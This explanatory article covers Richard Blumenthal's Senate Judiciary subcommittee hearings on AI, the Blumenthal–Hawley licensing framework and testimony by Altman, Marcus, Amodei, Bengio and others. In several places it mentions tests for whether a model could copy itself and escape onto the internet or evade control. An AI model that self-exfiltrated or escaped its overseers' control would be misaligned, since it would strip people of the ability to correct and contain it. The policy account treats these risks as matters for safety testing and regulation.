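# Richard Blumenthal's Senate hearings and licensing framework for advanced AI

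## Blumenthal, the Senate subcommittee and what an AI licence means

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, led one of the earliest sustained efforts in the United States Congress to write rules for advanced artificial intelligence. In 2023 and 2024 he chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, where he held six hearings on AI. In September 2023 he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a one-page statement of principles. Its central proposal was to require a licence, meaning government permission, to develop the most capable or riskiest AI systems. A new independent oversight body would grant or refuse the licences. Congress never enacted the framework. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that would make federal testing of advanced models compulsory.

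Blumenthal was Connecticut's attorney general from 1991 until he entered the Senate in January 2011. Hawley had held the same office in Missouri. As a Republican he was a less obvious advocate of new regulation, but he was openly hostile to the large technology companies. At the July 2023 hearing (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation*, printed 2024), he mentioned those companies' profitability and added, "I'm not interested in that at all." Both men believed that Congress had left social media to the companies that ran it, that this had harmed children, and that AI was a chance to do better.

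### Why Congress took notice in spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023, less than four months after its chatbot ChatGPT had made such systems famous. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it, which enables it to answer questions, draft essays and write software. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. It also invented facts and stated them confidently. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, was most struck by its ability to turn a napkin sketch of a website into working code. Other programs made pictures from written descriptions or copied a person's voice from recordings.

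An open letter, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to GPT-4, soon asked for a six-month pause so that society could consider the risks. In May, Hawley said the subcommittee could not have held its hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Blumenthal's worries at the hearing included deepfakes, voice-cloning fraud and housing discrimination, and he called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps the biggest nightmare (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Durbin was blunter about Congress, saying the founders had designed the Senate to "slow things down". His committee had just approved four bills on the abuse of children through social media, a problem that had gone almost two decades without attention.

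### What a subcommittee can do

A Senate subcommittee is a small panel that answers to a larger committee. *Committee Types and Roles* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, counts 16 standing committees in the Senate with 70 subcommittees among them. A subcommittee may consider a bill first and recommend a version of it to the full committee, which can repeat that work, review it or pass it along. A bill becomes law only after the Senate and the House pass the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto, so Blumenthal's subcommittee could not by itself require an AI company to change anything.

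The subcommittee's main power was to gather information in public. A chair has broad latitude over how to run a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), and can hold one before any bill exists. No rule requires a committee to write legislation based on the testimony, or to vote on a bill after holding hearings. The Judiciary Committee customarily puts witnesses under oath, which exposes them to a perjury charge if they lie. Senators can also send written questions after the session. Four senators sent questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his replies went into the permanent record with his spoken testimony, where people can later check what the company told Congress about its own technology.

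Compelling witnesses to testify is harder than televised hearings suggest. Senate rules allow committees and subcommittees to subpoena witnesses and documents, as the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) explains, but most committees attach conditions. In 2023 and 2024, the chair of the Judiciary Committee needed either a committee vote or the approval of the ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party, to issue a subpoena, according to the law firm Covington (2023). In May 2023, Blumenthal spoke of inviting more industry leaders, some of whom had already agreed to come.

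All six hearings shared the main title "Oversight of AI". The first two led up to the framework and its licence, and the third, held days after the framework's release, covered it. Company executives and academics testified at each of these three. The later hearings took up narrower subjects. Most witnesses at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: The Future of Journalism* (2024) were publishers and broadcasters, and most at the next hearing were deepfake specialists. Former employees of AI companies testified at the last, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives* (2024).

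| Date | Subtitle | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University, emeritus) |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Mila and Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally (NVIDIA), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
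| 10 January 2024 | The Future of Journalism | Roger Lynch (Condé Nast), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York) |
| 16 April 2024 | Election Deepfakes | Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (DeepMedia), David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state) |
| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (University of California, Berkeley) |

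*The Future is Here* (2023), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, counted the July session as the Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of the year, but only the second for Blumenthal's subcommittee. Blumenthal lost the chair when Republicans took the Senate majority in January 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress* lists Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as the subcommittee's new chair, with Blumenthal and Hawley as ordinary members. It also lists Hawley as chair of the subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism.

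### A framework, a bill and the way to a vote

A bill is a proposed law written in legal language. After a senator introduces it, it receives a number and goes to a committee, and senators can amend and vote on every line. It therefore has to settle questions that a page of principles can leave open, such as which models the law covers, who pays for the new agency, how large the fines are and where a company can appeal. A framework has no standing in Senate procedure, so senators cannot vote it into law. They publish one to learn who would support a bill and what changes those supporters would want.

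At the hearing four days after the framework's release, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Blumenthal called the framework "basically a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation". He said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the text to draw comment, and he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, praised the framework and noted that it deliberately left some questions unanswered. The two senators had already introduced an actual bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, some weeks before the July hearing. It was meant only to keep AI companies from using Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

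A licensing bill might also have gone to a committee other than Blumenthal's. His subcommittee has jurisdiction over legal issues in technology, including online privacy, civil rights and the effects of emerging technologies, according to a press release carried by PublicNow (2024). It can therefore hold hearings on nearly anything to do with AI, but it does not have exclusive control over AI bills. The Senate refers a bill according to its main subject, and a plan for a new technology regulator could easily go to the Commerce Committee, whose members had taken no part in the subcommittee's preparation unless they served on both. Election deepfakes raised the same problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI: Election Deepfakes* (2025) shows that when Blumenthal took up the subject in April 2024, he acknowledged that the Rules Committee, under Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, would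 oversee much of the legislation.

Senate hearings on AI sometimes overlapped. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee opened its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023) at 10 a.m. on 16 May 2023, the hour of Altman's appearance. On 12 September, Blumenthal's subcommittee held a hearing on the same day as a Senate Commerce Committee subcommittee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller (2023) pointed out that both came one day before the first AI Insight Forum of Charles Schumer, the Democratic majority leader. Schumer and his partners held nine such forums that autumn. The Office of Senator Rounds, one of those partners, describes them as a complement to the committee hearings, but they also gave the leader who controlled the Senate's schedule an AI process of his own.

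Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a minority can block them. In 2023 and 2024 Democrats and allied independents held 51 seats, so a contested AI bill needed at least nine Republicans even if every Democrat supported it, and it then had to pass a House with a Republican majority. Hawley's backing of the framework therefore mattered, but he was only one of the nine. A subcommittee chair also cannot put a bill before the full Senate. In July 2023 Hawley complained of "absolutely zero movement" towards floor votes on the big technology companies, and in April 2024 he was still asking the leaders of both parties to schedule votes on AI bills that he considered ready.

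### Registration, testing, approval and licences

People in the AI debate often use "licensing" for any rule that puts a government office between a developer and the public. The word covers four duties, which differ in what the authority learns and whether it can say no.

Registration is a duty to tell an authority that a company or a model exists. For example, someone who sets up a company files its name, address and a few other details with the state's business register. A clerk checks that the form is complete but doesn't assess the quality of the business. With a register for AI, the government would know who is training large models and whom to call when something goes wrong. Developers would be legally required to register, but would need no further permission to carry on.

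Compulsory testing goes further, because the developer has to submit the model for evaluation. It works like a periodic vehicle inspection, in which the owner must bring the car in and a mechanic checks the brakes. The legislature decides separately what happens if the car fails. It can order the car off the road until the owner repairs it, or require only a written record of the fault. The same choice exists for AI, and it is easy to overlook because two bills can both include "mandatory testing" even if only one lets the government stop a dangerous release.

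Under a system of approval before release, a company may not release a product until a regulator approves it. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence from trials and approved that drug for a stated use. The company bears the burden of proof and must meet it again for each new drug, even if it already has twenty approved. Approval applies to a particular product and comes just before its public release.

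A licence is permission to carry on an activity, which an authority can refuse or later revoke. A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant needs one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission examines both the applicant and the plant's design, attaches conditions, and sends inspectors for as long as the reactor operates. This continuing control over the operator is the main difference between a licence and the approval of a drug. The two can overlap, since a licence may require registration, regular tests and separate approval for each new product.

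Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to give real help with making a dangerous virus. If the law requires only registration, officials know the model exists but perhaps not what it can do. Compulsory testing should reveal the danger if the tests are good, but whether the company may release the model anyway depends on the details of the law. Requiring approval before release keeps the model off the market, though the company might still use it internally or thieves might steal it. A development licence can also impose security requirements before training begins, and withdrawing the licence can halt the company's next model as well. None of these powers can recall a model whose trained parameters are already on thousands of private computers, so the timing of a refusal matters as much as the power to refuse.

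People who supported AI licences could mean different things by the term. At the September 2023 hearing, Blumenthal spoke of licences for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development". Smith, who supported Blumenthal, asked for licences for advanced models and for uses in high-risk settings. Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, supported only enhanced licensing, where necessary, for AI services in high-risk sectors. Under Dally's approach, a hospital's diagnostic tool would need a licence, but the developer of the general-purpose model it runs on might not need one to train that model.

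In his opening statement in May 2023, Blumenthal called for a duty on companies to test their systems and disclose known risks, access for independent researchers, limits or bans on some uses, and legal liability when AI causes harm. He did not mention licences. Ten weeks later, a licensing regime was first on his list of rules on which he saw agreement forming between the parties.

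## The May 2023 hearing with Sam Altman and the idea of licensing AI models

The idea of a licence came from a witness, Sam Altman, whose company had made ChatGPT. At the hearing on 16 May 2023, he suggested that the government consider licensing the most powerful AI models. A Republican and a Democrat each took up the idea before the session ended.

To illustrate a more immediate danger, Blumenthal began by playing a recording in which he seemed to warn about disinformation, the exploitation of personal data and biased algorithms. He then said he had neither written nor spoken the words. ChatGPT had written the text, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, and voice software trained on his floor speeches had read it aloud. When he asked ChatGPT why it had chosen those themes, it cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights, and he thanked Altman for the endorsement.

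Then he asked what would have happened if the voice had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. Someone listening at home might have believed it. This worked well as a warning, but it did little to support licences for advanced models, since Blumenthal had produced the voice with existing software. Altman made a similar distinction later in the hearing, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii brought up a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, Altman said such images should carry a label. Hirono replied that a labelling rule needs no licensing scheme. Altman agreed, and said he wanted licences for the much stronger systems that might come later.

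### What the three witnesses wanted

In his opening statement, Altman proposed "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before release, but voluntarily and to its own standards. Altman thought governments would have to intervene as models grew more powerful. His main concern was artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He told Hirono that governments should treat it as seriously as other very powerful technologies.

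Jon Ossoff of Georgia pointed out that any such law would have to define what it covered, and asked Altman to try. Altman said the easiest method was to set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, though the number would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a list of capabilities. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman named the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Startups, academic researchers and open-source projects below the line would face lighter rules.

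The senators did not pursue two problems with Altman's preferred capability threshold. It is awkward for a licence that covers development as well as release, because a developer can estimate computing power before training starts but often finds out what a model can do only by testing it afterwards. Persuasion was also a strange criterion for a rule about future systems, because models on the market in 2023 might already have met it. Earlier in the hearing, Gary Marcus had told the senators about research suggesting that opinionated language models were already changing their users' views.

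Marcus, a psychologist who had founded AI companies, was more worried that existing products were unreliable. He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of a new drug. If a company was going to put a product in front of a hundred million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". The company would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, for qualified outside scientists to judge.

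Marcus also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the authority to recall them. He had turned to policy because of a case in which no one had that authority. In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot, known as Sydney, advised the journalist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, after it ran into trouble, and Meta had done the same with its Galactica model. Marcus said he would have temporarily withdrawn Sydney too, but Microsoft kept it running. In his written answers after the hearing, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) added that the companies should pay for inspections, including random audits.

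Marcus and Altman both supported a new agency, but their rules would cover different products. Marcus's review depended on how many people would use a system, so it would cover a mediocre chatbot with a hundred million users, which might not need a licence under Altman's proposal. It might never cover a dangerous model that a company kept for its own staff, although Altman's proposal would require a licence for that model. Marcus was content for companies to try products on a million or even ten million people first, because problems would show up while there was still time to act. That makes sense for false medical advice, but it's much less reassuring for a model that can help one user make a pathogen.

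Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both of them about where regulation should begin. Her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023), compared AI to a wrench. A mechanic can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and the rules for those products depend on their use rather than on the wrench. She wanted Congress to regulate AI in the same way, with light rules for a chatbot that recommends restaurants and strict ones for a system that helps decide who gets a loan, a home or a job. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to assess the effects on the public and test for bias. She wrote that regulating the technology apart from its applications would be "a serious error" because it would arbitrarily hold back innovation.

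Montgomery opposed a new agency mostly because she did not want Congress to delay action on present harms while it built one. Existing regulators already had authority over lending, hiring and other fields. Chris Coons of Delaware objected that those regulators were short of resources and legal powers, and she agreed. When Cory Booker of New Jersey later asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she said "Absolutely," but her next answer was about giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI. Montgomery (2023) was clearer in her op-ed for The Hill, where she wrote that the United States had "a checkered history with creating new regulatory agencies" and that Congress should make better use of the ones it had.

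Hirono identified the weakness in the wrench comparison. She said the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she could not see how a regulator would separate those uses. Rules for uses work best when a company buys a system for a known purpose, such as a bank buying software to screen loan applications. IBM sold AI to businesses of that kind and had no consumer chatbot, while OpenAI's customers could ask its product for almost anything.

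### Graham's comparison with nuclear power

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, listed three ways to protect consumers from a product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. He said people can't simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls who may build one and how. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for it.

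Marcus answered "Absolutely" when Graham asked about an agency. Montgomery said she "would have some nuances". Graham kept interrupting her until she said she did not think a new agency was necessary, and that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Graham could not understand how anyone could oppose an agency for what might be the most transformative technology ever. He advised the committee to create one that could issue and revoke licences, and argued that a company that could lose its whole business would have a strong reason to behave. Altman said revocation should clearly be among the agency's powers.

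The comparison made the idea easy to grasp, and it rightly emphasised an agency's power to close a reactor before an accident rather than fine the owner afterwards. But nuclear regulators can hold an applicant to detailed engineering standards, and in 2023 nobody had comparable standards for a language model. A model is also harder to contain than a reactor, because anyone who obtains the model's parameters can copy them. Graham himself raised the problem of foreign developers, and said that a global arrangement would never work without doing something about China. Altman replied that a world organisation might not be necessary, but that some set of controls would need to have global effect.

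Graham and Altman also agreed on less than it seemed. Graham asked about "these tools" in general and compared them with ladders, which have safety standards and makers that customers can sue. Altman wanted licences only above a threshold. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had decided that Congress could never keep up with technology by itself, later repeated the nuclear analogy and applied it to any "AI system". Altman called it a great analogy. A senator could have left believing that OpenAI had accepted a licence for the existing ChatGPT, although Altman had told Hirono that he did not mean current models.

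Durbin, the committee's chair, was surprised to hear this from companies. He said he could not recall large corporations coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again".

### Kennedy asks for specific rules

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to move the witnesses from general support for regulation to specific rules. He asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that "a berserk wing" of the AI community could end up killing everyone. He then asked them to say in plain English which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day.

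Montgomery began with transparency, and Kennedy asked her what she meant. Marcus proposed a safety review, a monitoring agency and more money for safety research. Altman then gave the most detailed description of an AI licence that the subcommittee heard that day. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. The agency would enforce safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. A model would have to pass specific tests before release. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then audit whether it met the standards. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a system, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

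Altman promised to send Kennedy more detail, and Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of tests a model must pass before release. Altman (2023) replied to the committee on 22 June in *Questions for the Record*, describing how OpenAI decided whether to release a model. An internal safety board reviewed models that were likely to have significantly new abilities, while small changes to existing models went through fewer tests. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of outputs in a risky category that a model should refuse. At other times it asked whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point that it considered safe enough. Altman enclosed OpenAI's published account of GPT-4's dangers and its work to reduce them.

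That is a reasonable description of a company's judgement, but it isn't a list of tests with pass marks. An agency that refuses a licence needs grounds it can defend to the applicant and perhaps to a court. In June 2023 the leading developer could not give Congress a standard for such refusals, and Altman wrote that standardised tests for dangerous capabilities were still a subject of active research. The agency would have had to develop the science while deciding cases, or rely on the companies for it.

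In the same letter, Altman supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He compared them to the rules for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licence holders could be required to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. He wrote that many questions remained open, including how to define the models and how to avoid unnecessary burdens on smaller firms. This proposal was softer than his spoken one, because assessing risks is easier than passing a test and his written answer on legislation did not mention revoking licences.

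### The threat to humanity's existence

Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal said was his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

The words Blumenthal had just read aloud were about human extinction, not job losses, but Altman did not correct him. He said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and that it was good at doing tasks rather than whole jobs. He expected some jobs to disappear and better ones to replace them. Montgomery also answered about jobs and described IBM's training programmes.

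After giving his own view of employment, Marcus said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. He said Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is" and that he thought it was relevant to find out. Blumenthal invited Altman to reply. Altman said his worst fears were that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". He still did not mention extinction. Blumenthal thanked him and gave the floor to Hawley.

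Altman may have judged that talk of extinction would make him sound eccentric at his first appearance before Congress, or he may have thought the senators had more use for nearer problems. The transcript doesn't show which, but it does show that he was willing to discuss catastrophe when a question called for technical detail. He told Ossoff about biological agents and Kennedy about models that copy themselves, and he tied the self-copying test to Kennedy's hypothesis about AI killing everyone. A listener who heard only the answer about his worst fear would have missed why he wanted a licence. A licence that can stop a model before release makes much more sense as a way to prevent a pandemic than as a way to prevent unemployment, since a test before release can't show how many people a model will put out of work.

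Near the end, Altman said the hearing had spent most of its time on current risks. He thought that was appropriate, but also wanted time for the risks of more capable systems. Blumenthal agreed that those dangers might be "closer than a lot of people appreciate". Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, then said for the record that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious in person in a way that did not come across on television.

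Hawley asked whether companies should stop development for six months, as the open letter after GPT-4 had urged. Marcus had signed the letter, but said he mainly wanted to delay wide deployment until developers had good safety cases. Altman rejected a fixed-length pause. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model must meet before training, and said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal also opposed one, saying that "the world won't wait" and that foreign adversaries would carry on. That left licensing as the strongest restraint still under discussion.

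### Whether a new agency could keep up

Blumenthal did not endorse a licensing agency that day. Late in the hearing, drawing on his experience as a federal prosecutor and state attorney general, he told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without enough resources, including both money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em". He said anyone could think of five failures for every success in government regulation. His examples included the Food and Drug Administration and the International Atomic Energy Agency, two of the bodies the witnesses had held up as models.

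The warning applied directly to Altman's plan. Inspectors who have to decide whether a model could help design a pathogen need to understand both the biology and the model, and people with that knowledge could earn far more at the companies they would inspect. Marcus had asked for a cabinet-level organisation partly because he thought the risks were too numerous and the field was moving too fast for agencies that dealt with AI only part of the time. He did not explain how the government would recruit the staff.

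Hawley doubted the idea. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that he would rather let injured people sue AI companies. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more, and that existing law had gaps where no one knew which rules applied. Four months later, Hawley backed a framework that included both a new oversight body and a right to sue.

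Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Marcus worried about a show of regulation that burdened small companies and changed little else. Montgomery worried about letting companies escape responsibility for present harms. Altman first warned that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also warned that the rules might fall on startups, when the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

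### Altman's return to the Senate in 2025

Two years later that danger had become central to his testimony. On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at "Winning the AI Race", a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by the Republican Ted Cruz of Texas. It was his first appearance in Congress since the Blumenthal hearing, Fortune (2025) reported, and he told a mostly friendly audience that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release.

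Altman was also less supportive than the other industry witnesses of a much milder idea, having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency without licensing powers, set AI standards. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed this. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president. "I don't think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful."

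Altman based his case on competition and investment. He told the committee that AI companies needed to know what rules they would face and to be able to train models and compete globally. "Of course there need to be some guardrails," he said, and he later asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". His model was the early internet, which he credited with helping the country to flourish. At the Blumenthal hearing, senators of both parties had treated the light regulation of online platforms as a mistake they did not want to repeat. Altman himself answered "not particularly" when asked in 2025 whether the internet age had protected children well.

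Altman's 2025 claim that compulsory vetting would be disastrous contradicts what he told Kennedy in 2023, that a model should have to pass specific tests before release, whatever he still thought about artificial general intelligence. On a charitable reading, he was rejecting only a broad European-style system and still accepted strict rules for a few extreme cases. This would fit his position in 2023, when he wanted licences only for highly capable future models and warned about falling behind China. But by 2025 OpenAI had released models stronger than GPT-4, so the future he had described to Hirono was at least closer.

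Marcus had already given the senators a less charitable account of OpenAI in 2023, with Altman beside him. He said that the sums at stake were "mindboggling" and that "missions drift". OpenAI had promised to work free of any need for financial return, he said, but seven years later it was largely beholden to Microsoft. By the 2025 hearing, Altman was promoting Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States, and ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users. A rule that delayed each new model would have cost OpenAI far more than it would have two years earlier. Donald Trump, back in the White House, wanted to remove what he saw as barriers to AI, and Cruz opened the session by attacking even voluntary guidance from government agencies. Money, politics and a sincere fear of China would all have pushed Altman in the same direction, so his testimony alone can't show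 which mattered most.

At the close of the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal described industries that tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and then dislike every rule proposed. He thought the witnesses were different, and called their willingness to take part "genuine and authentic".

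## The July 2023 hearing on catastrophic risk with Amodei, Bengio and Russell

Blumenthal's second AI hearing, on 25 July 2023, covered the dangers that Altman had been slow to name in May. All three witnesses had signed a public statement placing the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, maker of the chatbot Claude. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Stuart Russell of Berkeley had spent the previous decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

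Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Blumenthal praised the commitments as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He wanted the hearing to produce recommendations specific enough to write into law.

### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

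Amodei (2023) began his argument with the speed of progress. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, he estimated an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He thought the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year. Chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year, or 30- to 8,000-fold over two to three years. He therefore urged the senators to make policy for the technology of 2025 or 2026 rather than for the chatbots of 2023.

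That formula measures a model's inputs, and a thirtyfold increase in them doesn't translate into any particular skill. Amodei relied on a study of biology to make the link to a specific danger. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and he told the senators that this helped protect the public from attacks. The researchers examined whether existing models could supply that knowledge.

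They found that the models could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that in two to three years models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, which would let many more people attempt a large-scale attack. In writing, he made the forecast conditional on nobody putting appropriate safeguards in place, but he left that condition out of his opening statement. The condition makes the forecast harder to test. If 2026 passed without such an attack, that wouldn't prove him wrong, because a model might have the knowledge but refuse to share it.

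The senators could not check the study using public information. Amodei described its findings at what he called a very coarse level of detail and offered private briefings to any senator who wanted more. He said government officials had already received briefings and had all found the results disquieting. He gave no success rates, no number of tasks and no comparison with people who had only a search engine. Keeping the steps secret was sensible, because a list of what the models could explain would also have shown which information is hard to find elsewhere. Success rates would have revealed much less, and without them Congress had to rely on the word of a company that sold AI and wanted a reputation for safety.

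Some related evidence was public, so other scientists could criticise it. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, cited researchers who had repurposed a drug-discovery system and obtained designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. He also cited an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students and explained how to produce them. Neither study showed that a novice could do the laboratory work. The chatbots might also have repeated what a patient student could find online, whereas Amodei's claim was about knowledge that such a student couldn't find.

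Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said that Anthropic had used leading experts as testers, while another company had used graduate students. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that they needed a very high level of expertise, but he cared more that the rules could change. He said testers would sometimes discover that a test they had trusted was worthless, and he wanted a system that would incorporate such lessons automatically, as aviation had after its early crashes.

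### Amodei's three recommendations

Amodei's first recommendation was that the United States secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on company servers. He said developers of frontier models should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. Hawley asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production, and Amodei acknowledged that a very large fraction of chips passed through the island. He thought new American factories would take perhaps five to seven years to replace that supply, and he expected the biological danger to arrive sooner.

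Second, Amodei recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release. Tests for national security risks would come first, and others could cover bias, privacy or a system's ability to escape control. He wanted third parties and government experts to take part. He accepted that such standards might lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and wrote that this might be necessary, though he hoped companies would instead race to be the first to pass.

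This was a demand for approval before release and for earlier checks, not for a licence. Amodei told Hawley that he had no preference between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones, as long as the government acted fast. He suggested aiming for 2025 or 2026, and saw some chance that the biological danger would arrive in 2024. If nothing was restraining AI systems by then, he said, "we're going to have a really bad time".

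Amodei's third recommendation was that Congress fund the science of measuring AI systems, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a proposed national computing resource for researchers. Developers could not easily discover everything a model might do without first releasing it widely, and wide release was what created the risk. He warned that without reliable measurements, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". The same gap had appeared in Altman's letter to Kennedy a month earlier. Amodei was therefore asking the government to start blocking models within about two years, based on tests that nobody had yet perfected.

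Amodei also answered the objection that someone so worried about AI should not be building it. He said that the benefits would be profound, that adversaries would gain the technology if Americans gave it up, and that safety research often required powerful models. Hawley was worried about concentrated ownership of AI, which the tests Amodei proposed would not prevent. Hawley cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. For Hawley, the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI.

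### Bengio's four factors

Bengio had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he gave a range of a few years to a couple of decades. The shorter timeline worried him most, because scientists and governments would probably need more than five years to prepare. At the hearing, he quoted Altman as having said that AI could go "terribly wrong", but Altman's actual words were "quite wrong".

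He then set out four factors that governments could influence:

- **Access** is about who can use or alter a powerful system, and under what rules and supervision. On his blog, Bengio included the number of people with access as well as their identity.
- **Alignment** is the extent to which a system acts as its operators intend and in keeping with society's values. Bengio wanted governments to ban powerful systems that were not convincingly safe.
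- **Raw intellectual power** depends on the algorithms, the computing resources and the data that go into a system.
- **Scope of actions** is a system's ability to cause harm, either directly, for example over the internet, or by influencing people.

The list is useful because a government can act on one factor even when it can't yet control another. Nobody in 2023 knew how to guarantee alignment, but a regulator could still limit who had access to a strong model, or require its developer to keep it off the internet during testing. The list also helps explain why Bengio, who had advocated open source for his whole career, told Blumenthal that one immediate fix was to stop releasing large pretrained models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer control who has access, and anyone can cheaply retrain the model for a new purpose and connect it to whatever they like.

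Amodei largely agreed, though he thought the open models released so far carried limited risks. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change how the model behaves, but it can't do any of this after an uncontrolled release. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about its LLaMA model, whose first version leaked.

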